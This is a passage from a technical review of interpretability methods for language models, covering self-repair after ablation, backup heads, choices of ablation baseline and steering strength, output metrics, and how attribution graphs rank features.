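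The persona study is weak evidence on how common this is, because Danilov and colleagues give no numbers for their preliminary check. The ablation may also have failed because some of the features never drove the behaviour. The main evidence that they did comes from steering at twice each feature's peak activation. At that strength, between 20 and 36 of the 50 random directions tried in each layer also passed the test for a consistent effect. Most of those effects were incoherent, and none made the model behave more like its default assistant, so the assistant features are probably not artefacts. But a feature that can produce a behaviour under strong steering may still contribute little to it normally, in which case the failed ablation measured its contribution correctly.

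A more informative test would ablate all the related features together, at every token where they are active, and compare the result with ablating an equally active group of unrelated features. Researchers who build attribution graphs already group related features into supernodes, which would be natural groups to ablate.

### How attention moves to another copy

Attention layers have a compensation mechanism of their own, because weight taken from one position moves to others that may hold the same information.

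*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* illustrates this with three positions that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves all the weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing the first two positions' scores moves all the weight to the third, and the output falls to 0. The first two positions behave like A and B in the OR network.

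The loss is small rather than zero when a third position has some weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and the same values, the output is 0.90. Removing the first score raises the other two weights to 0.82 and 0.18, so the output falls by 0.08. Removing the first two scores together lowers the output by 0.90, more than five times the sum of the two single effects.

The measured effect of ablating attention to a token also depends on where the researcher intervenes. In this example, setting the first weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, lowers the output by 0.45, while removing the corresponding score before the softmax lowers it by 0.08.

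The gradient with respect to a score has the same problem as the ablation. Write s for the attention weights and g for the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The slope with respect to the score of position j is then

sⱼ × sum over the other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If every position with a substantial weight has a similar g, the differences are close to zero and so is the gradient, even though each g may be large.

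*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports that this happened in every input tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The researchers looked only at the most important 1% of attention weights, and counted a case when the slopes varied little among positions with a weight above 0.01. The counts depend on these thresholds, which the researchers chose to get a manageable set of examples. In those examples, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

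### Measuring self-repair

In the examples so far, the duplicate information exists before the ablation. Self-repair concerns what later components do afterwards. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the observed change with the change expected from the lost direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

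Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else responds. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If later components restore more than 0.5, the logit rises, so the ablation effect has the opposite sign from the one expected from the head's direct contribution.

The measure covers every response to the ablation, whatever its cause. *The Hydra Effect* uses two toy models to illustrate the main possibilities. In each, a component writes x, which normally equals 1, and a later component responds to it.

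| | Later component, normally | Output, normally | Later component after removing x | Output after removing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing x has no total effect in either model, and the formula gives a self-repair of 1 in both. But in the erasure model, the later component always cancelled x's contribution to the output, while in the backup model, x produced the whole output until the researcher removed it. The researcher can only tell the two models apart by checking what the later component contributed before the ablation.

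### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-documented backups are the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when the three name movers in the indirect object circuit are missing. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone.

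To test whether the backups caused the recovery, the researchers ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because other components responded in turn.

Gong and colleagues then tried to find the backups without knowing which heads they were. For each head, they measured how much its ablation changed the model's predictions, first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and ranked the heads by the increase. This needs only two extra runs per candidate. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablation in the intact model and 67% for the best attribution method they tested on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets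 of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

Researchers can also find these backups with gradients if they compute them before and after removing the name movers. The change in the gradient-based score did almost as well as the change in the ablation effect, at 93.8%. But researchers must already know which components to remove. The method is also less reliable outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on several kinds of heads, its ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

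*The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation at the level of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements to average out noise. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the most likely token's logit was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also deprive later layers of information.

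In the examples examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more (layer 20 compensated for layer 18, for example), while most of the others barely changed. Late MLP layers that normally lower the most likely token's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance explained, and nearly all of the compensation there came from weaker suppression by MLPs. The name "Hydra effect" therefore fits the earlier layers better than layer 23, where the response looks more like the erasure model than the backup model.

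### Normalisation, neurons and noise

Rushing and Nanda tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. In every model, ablating many of the later-layer heads led to self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete.

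Some of it came from the final normalisation, which is not a response that the model could plausibly have learned as a backup. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, because its output tends to point in a similar direction to the outputs of other components. The smaller divisor then enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds, then

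change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the logit would rise by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda saw such reversals when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no attention or MLP layer can respond. For another head in that layer, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced its output with one from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

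They estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they clip each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They suggest it could almost equally mean that normalisation offsets the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the repair.

Part of the remaining self-repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Most of these neurons normally lower the correct token's logit, and they lower it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the selected cases. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda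 did not give an overall figure for the neurons' share, because small changes to the experiment could have changed it substantially.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, break down self-repair more completely for one task. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the correct name in indirect object prompts. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing less, and the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. That leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation.

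Repair varies widely around these averages. For a single head in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found tokens with no repair, tokens with partial repair, and tokens where the correct logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the effect of ablation had no clear relationship to the direct effect. An average repair of 70% therefore does not justify multiplying every direct contribution by 0.3 to predict the effect of an ablation on a given prompt.

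### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. In each model, they zero-ablated enough of the top retrieval heads to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits, then measured the logit difference between the two names on 2,000 new prompts. They also repeated the ablation while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

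| Model | Direct contribution removed | Measured change | Share repaired | Measured change with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% | −0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% | −0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% | −0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% | −1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% | −0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% | −1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that directly supported the correct name slightly increased its lead, so ablation and direct contribution disagreed in sign. The disagreement disappeared when the researchers blocked the model's responses to the removal. In the three larger models, the signs agreed, but the ablation effect was only about half to two-thirds of what direct contribution predicts.

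Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads. In the 410M model, these heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its final value. In the 12B model they reduce it by only 0.2, so an ablation can remove less suppression. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favor the right answer too strongly in their middle layers and that later heads correct this, but their evidence is correlational.

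Larger models still have backups, but they are more spread out. In the 12B model, the other attention heads together added only 0.07 logits after the ablation, yet holding the main responders at their normal outputs increased the damage by 0.30. The total may look small because some heads respond in opposite directions and cancel out. Accounting for 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in this model, compared with one in the 1B model. A search for one backup head could therefore succeed in a small model and fail in a large one, even if both have backups.

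The trend comes from one task, and the largest model is small by current standards. The trend also doesn't fit easily with the 70% restoration in the Chinchilla model, which has 7 billion parameters. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they differ in the task, the size of the ablated component and how they calculate the share, but they show that model size alone cannot predict the amount of repair. Training also affects the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the indirect object task increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9.

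Compensation also occurs when nothing is deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They chose a severe loss of precision on purpose, so these numbers do not represent normal compression. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with meaningless changes of the same size and found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed.

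### Whether repair switches on or was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components keep doing what they always do after an ablation. On their account, some components normally oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, so their opposition disappears when the signal does. They don't detect a fault and react to it, as the word "repair" suggests.

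An ablation cannot settle this because it tests only one new value. Suppose the output is x plus the contribution of a later component, and x is normally 1. In one model the later component contributes 0.8 × (1 − x), and in another it contributes ReLU(0.8 − x). Both contribute 0 normally and 0.8 when x is ablated to 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.8 in both models. They differ when x falls only to 0.9, where the first component contributes 0.08 and the second contributes nothing.

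In the first model, the gradient of the output at x = 1 is 0.2, which correctly predicts that removing x lowers the output by 0.2. In the second, the gradient is 1, so the predicted drop of 1 is five times too large. The gradient therefore reflects a proportional response, but not one that starts only after x has fallen past a threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, the researchers identified one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at each step measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict.

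For 68 of the 81, the contribution to the correct verdict changed linearly as the main neurons' signal weakened, with a slope clearly different from zero. It rose for 52 and fell for 16. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the contributions at intermediate steps well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers also tested ten later heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit. Seven followed a line, all contributing more as the signal weakened.

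This is good evidence that much of the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues' results also support this, since the backup heads contributed more with each name mover removed. The evidence is weaker that heads always respond by opposing less. A head whose contribution rises from +0.1 to +0.3 has the same slope as one whose contribution rises from −0.3 to −0.1, but only the second was opposing anything. The eight backup name movers contributed 0.57 in total before the ablation, so as a group they were already helping. Rushing and Nanda also found that these heads copy names on other kinds of text.

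The response is linear only between the activations for the two matching statements, and it flattens beyond them. Zero ablation can move a neuron well outside that range. The researchers also chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the directions are not a random sample. A threshold response could exist among untested components or under larger interventions.

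Rushing and Nanda suggest why models might have backups without detecting faults. Each layer may correct errors that remain in the residual stream's current version of the answer. Several heads could then make the same correction, and the earliest one usually does. If a researcher removes that head, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, so the later head can correct it. In support, they found heads that write less when their input includes a copy of their own output. But some common types of head, including those that continue repeated sequences, don't appear to have backups, so this can't describe everything a model does.

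### What a small ablation effect can prove

Researchers disagree about how much these problems undermine ablation. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about using it to find circuits. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still rank near the top even after substantial repair. If 70% repair reduces an effect of 5 to 1.5, that effect is still much larger than one of 0.1. Ablation is more likely to mislead for components near the cut-off, and in the narrow tasks where repair is complete or excessive.

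*The Hydra Effect* more cautiously suggests that models may be especially likely to compensate when important components are ablated. If so, ablation would systematically understate the importance of the components researchers most want to find, as well as making the ranking noisier. Danilov and colleagues go further and treat the weak effect of single ablations as a reason to use steering.

Part of the disagreement arises because an ablation tests whether the model needs a feature to produce an output, which is different from whether the feature contributed to that output. If two soldiers in a firing squad both hit the prisoner, stopping either one would not save him, but the soldiers still had something to do with his death. Similarly, a small ablation effect is direct evidence that the model can produce the output without the feature, at least on the prompts and with the replacement value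 that the researcher used. The feature may still have contributed to the original output.

But researchers should not assume redundancy whenever an attribution score fails to predict an ablation's effect. A feature that merely tracks a behaviour also has no effect when ablated, and any failed attribution score could be defended by appealing to unseen backups. A researcher who claims that a feature is redundant should be able to show that ablating it together with its suspected copies has a larger effect than the sum of their separate ablation effects, and a larger effect than ablating a comparable set of unrelated features. Restoring the feature after ablating the whole group should bring back part of the behaviour. For self-repair, ablating the feature while holding the suspected backups at their normal outputs should reveal the loss that the backups had hidden.

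These tests can fail too. Holding components at their normal outputs can itself do damage, which is probably why the loss in the 2.8B Pythia model with responses blocked was twice the contribution removed. A joint ablation that includes the wrong features will also miss a real backup. Still, repeated null results from well-chosen groups are much stronger evidence that a feature is unimportant than a single null result, even when the gradient is also zero.

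## How the choice of intervention changes the measured effect

The sign of an ablation effect can depend on the replacement value, as in the toy model with components a and b. In the simplest case, the output equals a feature's activation, which is 2 on the current prompt and 3 on average. Zero ablation then changes the output by −2, and mean ablation changes it by +1.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

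Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt. To compare it with the other two, suppose the activation is 2 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the output still equals the activation.

| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the activation is 2 | −2 | +1 | 0 or +2 |
| Change when the activation is 4 | −4 | −1 | −2 or 0 |
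| Average change | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared change | 10 | 1 | 2 |

When the output has the same slope on every prompt, mean and resample ablation leave the average output unchanged. They remove only the component's variation between prompts, while zero ablation also removes its constant contribution.

The choice of intervention matters for interpreting a null result. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B from May 2026, zero-ablating one attention head cut the activation of a feature that detects repeated words by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out that the head drives the feature, because a head that supplied 57% of the feature's activation at a constant level would produce much the same pattern.

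In nonlinear models, the replacement value can also make the output worse. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information about the current input from inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies on a single component to choose between two labels. If it only loses that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the replacement comes from an input with the other label, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second.

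Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by replacing the component with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information, because their replacements don't depend on the current input either. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from these three methods to spoofing. They measured damage as KL divergence for the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They also ran a counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names.

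| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Because KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small changes, this ninefold difference corresponds to only about a threefold difference in the change in logits. Resampling did nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, in line with the linear example. But mean ablation did three times as much damage as optimal ablation. In a linear model with squared error, the mean would be the optimal constant, so later layers probably respond quite nonlinearly.

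Optimal ablation is a sensible way to measure how much a task depends on a component, but it can't settle a disagreement about sign. It measures divergence from the original predictions, which is never negative, so a head that supports the correct answer and a head that suppresses it both get positive scores. Counterfactual ablation can keep the sign if the researcher measures a logit difference, but it needs carefully matched prompts, and the replacement activation may still carry useful information about the original prompt.

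Mean ablation also changes sparse features on tokens where they are inactive. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the change at each token is the reference average minus the current activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token of a 100-token prompt and zero elsewhere, and the reference average is 0.1. Mean ablation lowers the feature by 9.9 on the active token and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other 99. If all tokens affected the output equally, these changes would cancel exactly. Zero ablation would change the feature only on the active token.

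### Every connection in a fly-vision model

Language models have too many features for anyone to ablate them all under several baselines. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this for a much smaller network that models the fruit fly's visual system and was trained to estimate motion in video. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's neurons, with 604 classes of connection among 64 cell types. Dhawan ablated each connection class separately in ten trained versions of the network, then measured the motion it estimated for ordinary moving stripes and the reversed motion it estimated when the stripes' contrast flipped at each step.

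A connection's signal was replaced with zero, its average over other videos, or its recorded value during the other behaviour. On average, only five to seven of the 20 most influential connections were the same under all three replacements.

The usual gradient score predicts the effect of setting a connection to zero. To match another baseline, Dhawan included the predicted effect of the replacement signal:

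predicted change = −(slope for connection strength × strength) + (slope for input signal · replacement signal)

The table shows how well each version of the score agreed with the measured effects, averaged over models and behaviours.

| Baseline of the score | Baseline of the ablation | Rank correlation, all connections | AUROC for the true top 20 | Share of the true top 20 in the score's top 20 |
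|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Zero | Average over other videos | 0.13 | 0.933 | 48.5% |
| Average over other videos | Average over other videos | 0.87 | 0.970 | 65.5% |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.12 | 0.943 | 48% |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.79 | 0.961 | 57% |

A mismatched baseline nearly eliminated the rank correlation but hardly affected how well the score identified the most important connections. Matching the baseline raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.78 even among connections with large effects, so noise among tiny effects doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

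Sign errors could explain the pattern. If a mismatched score gets an effect's size roughly right but its sign wrong, as in the opening example, the connection still looks important but moves to the opposite end of a signed ranking. Dhawan doesn't report how often the signs agreed, so this is a guess. Dhawan also concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention a score was built for, which is surely true, but rank correlations don't show how accurate the predicted sizes were.

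Integrated gradients reached a correlation of only 0.48 with the average-replacement effects, even with a matching baseline. The integration path changed all 604 connections together, while each ablation changed one.

The measured effect also depends on which data the average comes from. When Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over the same video, a search found small sets of connections (median 4.5) that seemed to reproduce most of the model's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages differed between videos, so the supposedly ablated connections still supplied information about the motion.

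Better baselines also removed the apparent evidence for Dhawan's prediction that attribution would disproportionately miss inhibitory connections. With same-video averages and zero-baseline scores, 63% of the important connections that attribution patching missed were inhibitory, compared with about 48% of all important connections. With averages from other videos and matched scores, the figures were 50% and 43 to 46%, with no detectable difference. Dhawan changed the ablation and the score together, so the comparison doesn't show which correction mattered more.

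### How strongly and where to steer

Gradient scores predict the effect of weak steering well, but researchers usually steer strongly enough to change the text. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the correct sign for nearly every feature. At five times that strength, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

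Stronger steering can also reverse an effect. Consider a simplified model in which each token's logit changes in proportion to the steering strength. Let p be a token's probability and m the change in its logit per unit of strength. Then

slope of p = p × (m − average m over all tokens, weighted by probability)

A token gains probability while its m is above the average. But steering shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest m, which raises the average, so every other token eventually loses probability. Suppose three words start with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and have m equal to 0, 1 and 2:

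| Steering strength | "fine" | "pleased" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The slope for "pleased" is +0.10 at the start, which correctly predicts that the word's probability will rise under weak steering. At a steering strength of 6, however, the probability has fallen far below its starting value.

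Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that most tokens follow this rise and fall in a similar simplified model, and observed the pattern in eleven language models. They used the average difference between two sets of prompts as the steering direction, so the result doesn't directly cover autoencoder features. They also proved that extremely strong steering makes a transformer's output independent of the prompt, because the steering vector dominates the residual stream and normalisation shrinks everything else to almost nothing. An effect measured at that strength therefore reflects the vector rather than how the model handled the prompt.

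The direction of a measured effect on a whole behaviour can also depend on the steering strength tested. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model acting as an agent in 50 scenarios. Without steering, the model made no tool calls in 38% of them. Steering towards tool use at a multiplier of 2 raised this to 58%, the opposite of the intended effect. At a multiplier of 3, the model made an average of 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, and most of them were web searches.

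Some steering experiments clamp a feature to a fixed value instead of adding to it, so the size of the edit depends on how active the feature already was. *AxBench* (2025) found that small clamp values, much like large ones, made the target concept more common and the model worse at following instructions. *AxBench* calls this trend odd and doesn't explain it.

The measured effect depends on the position of the edit as well as its strength. Suppose the output is twice a feature's activation on a country's name minus its activation on the last token, and the feature is active only on the name, with an activation of 1. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 2. Steering it up by 1 on the last token lowers the output by 1, while steering it up by 1 on both tokens raises the output by 1. All three results are correct. Ablation and last-token steering can both lower the output because they change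 the feature on different tokens.

Steering strengths reported for different positions are not comparable either. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum usable factor for a Gemma model was 5 when the researchers steered every prompt token and 50 when they steered only the last one. Yap steered a partly recurrent model towards autonomy at a multiplier of 2 and found a large effect when steering all tokens, a moderate effect when steering only the prompt, and no detectable effect when steering only the generated tokens. Yap concludes that this model's course of action is fixed while it processes the prompt, and links this to its architecture, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers.

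### Activations the model never produces

Patching, like strong steering, can create unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both originals were natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It also reports that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. One of them was replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction.

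Shifting an activation to an unnatural value is harmless for many purposes if the shift doesn't affect later layers. It becomes a problem when the unnatural activation triggers a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the score is the sum of three ReLU units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. They tried to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the two class averages.

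| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the classification both times. For one of the B activations, it does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. All three units are off at that activation, so a gradient score computed there would be zero and would fail to predict the measured change of +0.5. But the successful edit is also poor evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

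The same network illustrates a weakness of mean ablation. Each of the two natural A activations gives a positive score, but their average gives a score of 0. An average of natural activations may therefore be a value that the model never produces and that affects its output quite differently.

Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can appear harmless in one context and change the output in another. They recommend testing each intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from the natural distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers another option, steering along a curved path through natural activations, which kept the model's outputs closer to its natural behaviour than steering in a straight line. A gradient computed for the straight line would not predict the effect of the curved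 path, so a researcher who switches methods also needs to compute a new attribution score.

### Choosing the output measure

A single edit can have effects of opposite sign on different measures. If steering raises the correct answer's logit by 1 and the only other answer's logit by 2, the logit difference and the correct answer's probability both fall. If it raises both logits by 1, the logit difference and the probabilities don't change. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work, but they note that a logit difference misses anything that affects both answers equally.

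Measuring effects as changes in probability compresses them near 0 and 1. In their study of forbidden words, Wang and colleagues point out that raising a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22, while its probability rises by less than one percentage point. Near 0, this compression can hide suppression. If an answer has a probability of 1%, a component that raises its logit by 2 takes it to 6.9%, while one that lowers its logit by 2 takes it to 0.14%. The first component appears about seven times as important as the second, although their effects on the logit are equal and opposite.

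The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to occur. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in a patching experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name stood out much more when measured by probability (a ratio of 4.33) than by logit difference (1.22). *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) therefore reports both logits and probabilities.

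Researchers who study behaviour often generate text and have another model judge whether it contains a concept. This is closer to what users experience, but it can miss changes that a gradient score correctly predicts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions per prompt at each steering strength. If a concept's frequency rose from 0.1% to 1% between two strengths, the concept would probably not appear in either set of 32, despite the tenfold increase. The judge also needs to assess the quality of the text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) scored coherence separately because steering often introduced the intended topic while making the text worse.

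### Are interventions the ground truth?

Bhalla and colleagues judge an explanation by whether interventions have the effects it predicts. If a feature represents references to Paris, for example, increasing it should make the model mention Paris more. Dhawan argues instead that the choice of intervention determines which effect is measured, so a score built for a different intervention may disagree with that effect without being wrong.

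Whether an intervention should overrule an attribution score depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know what a particular edit will do to a particular output, running the edit gives the answer, and the attribution score is only an estimate. If the claim is about how the model produced its original answer, the intervention is also indirect evidence, because it measures a run that differs from the original. An edit can produce the expected output through the wrong mechanism, as Grant and colleagues' network shows. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because setting a feature to the same value can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge.

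Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation uniquely measures how well the model could have performed without the component. That is a good reason to use it for measuring importance, but a safety researcher may have a different question, such as whether suppressing a feature would make a harmful answer more likely, and no single baseline works for both.

If researchers treat every result as conditional on the intervention, they could excuse any failed prediction by finding a mismatch between the attribution score and the intervention afterwards. Specifying the intervention before computing the score prevents this.

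### What to match before calling it a disagreement

A score and an intervention disagree only if they describe the same change to the same computation. That requires matching:

- **The edit:** the same component, token positions, starting value and replacement value. For steering, this includes the strength, preferably stated relative to the feature's natural activations.
- **Everything else that moves:** whether components change one at a time or together, and whether later layers may respond. Direct contribution needs an intervention that freezes later layers, and the constrained patching that some researchers use with transcoder models freezes part of the network too.
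- **The output:** the same tokens, the same measure and the same sign convention.
- **The prompts and the averaging:** the same prompts, with the gradient multiplied by the change on each prompt before averaging.

Researchers can check a gradient score directly by running a small version of the intervention. They move the activation 1% of the way to its replacement value, multiply the measured change by 100, and compare the result with the score's prediction. If the two agree, the score and the intervention match, and any disagreement at full strength comes from nonlinearity along the way. If they disagree, the likely causes are a mismatch in the list above or an error in the code. The model should run at high numerical precision because rounding can obscure such a small change.

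## How attribution graphs rank features, and how well the rankings hold

An attribution graph traces one model output back through chains of features to the words of the prompt. Researchers rank the features by a score specific to these graphs, and usually test the ranking with an intervention also designed for them. Whether the ranking matches the intervention's effects depends partly on details that don't arise with attribution patching or ordinary ablation.

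*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the standard method for building attribution graphs and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model.

### Building the graph

The nonlinear functions inside MLP layers make it hard to say how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

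activation = encoder direction · residual stream, if this exceeds the feature's threshold, and otherwise 0

reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of (activation × output direction for layer ℓ) over all features at layer ℓ or earlier

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of the real MLPs. For the 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features produced the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

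To explain a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and record the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction. They add that difference back as a fixed error term, and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit on the prompt exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder whose features never became active would match just as well, with the error terms supplying the full MLP outputs.

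The graph has a node for each active feature at each token position, and further nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge = activation of s × linear weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to the value that is compared with its threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose software library *circuit-tracer* implements the method, describe the edges as exact direct effects as long as attention and normalisation stay frozen. Earlier feature graphs, like those of Marks and colleagues, relied on gradient estimates.

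Even an exact edge can mispredict the effect of an ablation because of the threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and its incoming edges add up to 1.1. An edge of 0.2 makes up 18% of that total. Removing it leaves 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely.

### The influence score

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes and discard most of them. They calculate each node's influence on the output in three steps:

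1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the edges along each path to get the path's strength, then add up the strengths of all paths from the node to the output.

If N is the matrix of normalised edges, the sums over all paths are the entries of

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

When the graph includes several possible output tokens, the score is an average weighted by their probabilities.

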